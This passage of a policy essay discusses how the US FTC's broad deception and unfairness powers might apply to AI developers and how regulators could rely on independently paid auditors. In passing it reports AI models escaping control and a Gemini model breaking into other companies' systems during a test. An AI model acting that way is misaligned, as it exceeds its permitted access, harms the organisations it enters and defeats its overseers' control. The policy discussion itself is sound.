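The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, enforces a much older and broader law. The law prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, whatever the product, but exempts a few kinds of business, such as banks. The FTC collects complaints from the public but doesn't have to resolve each one. It is therefore an example of a regulator that has a definition as broad as the GDPR's and is free to choose its cases.

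The FTC's record of enforcing its general prohibition is better than a critic of broad definitions might expect. Solove and Hartzog found in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that nearly all the agency's privacy cases had ended in settlements, and that companies studied these to work out what the agency expected, so a few cases influenced many companies. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the prohibition, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. That was about €4.5 billion at the time, more than all the data protection fines Ireland imposed in six years.

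Broad enforcement powers can also produce arbitrary results when a regulator's demands are vague. In 2013 the FTC brought a case against LabMD, a small medical laboratory, after a file of patient data had leaked through file-sharing software. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order because it told the company to have "reasonable" data security without specifying what that meant. The ruling was of little use to LabMD, which had stopped doing business while the case was still going on.

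In 2026 the FTC demanded documents from the frontier AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI about possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency later asked Anthropic's executives to testify and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

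The FTC's power over deception doesn't depend on a compute threshold or on whether a model was on the market when it escaped. If a company told customers that it kept its models under control and knew that it didn't, that statement could be deceptive. An unfairness case would be harder because the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and the obvious victims of the summer's incidents were other organisations.

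The FTC sent its first subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed break-ins. That is a good reason to start with them. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test, as Soares reports, but the FTC had already begun its inquiry by then, which could explain why Google wasn't included. If the FTC eventually acts against only one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it should be able to point to a difference in what they did, because the general prohibition is so broad that it could probably find something to allege against any of them.

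### Hiring the skill from outside

Regulators who can't recruit enough engineers could require companies to hire outside auditors. The auditors would do the testing, and officials would read the reports and act on any problems the auditors found. California dropped this idea from SB 53, but the AI Office's questions about outside evaluators suggest it wants to rely on them to some extent.

Outside audits add to a regulator's capacity only if the reports are honest, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of this arrangement on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors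 at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, sent other people to repeat some of the measurements, and later paid bonuses for accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors kept reporting pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new system were far less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether the random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements contributed most to these improvements.

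An AI regulator could copy all of these measures. It could collect a fee from each large developer, pay the auditors itself and repeat a sample of their tests, which would take far fewer staff than doing all the testing. It would still need some of its own engineers to tell careful audits from careless ones. Assigning auditors at random would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas measuring smoke from a chimney is a fairly common skill. Many of the people who can evaluate these models have also worked for one of the developers or want to.
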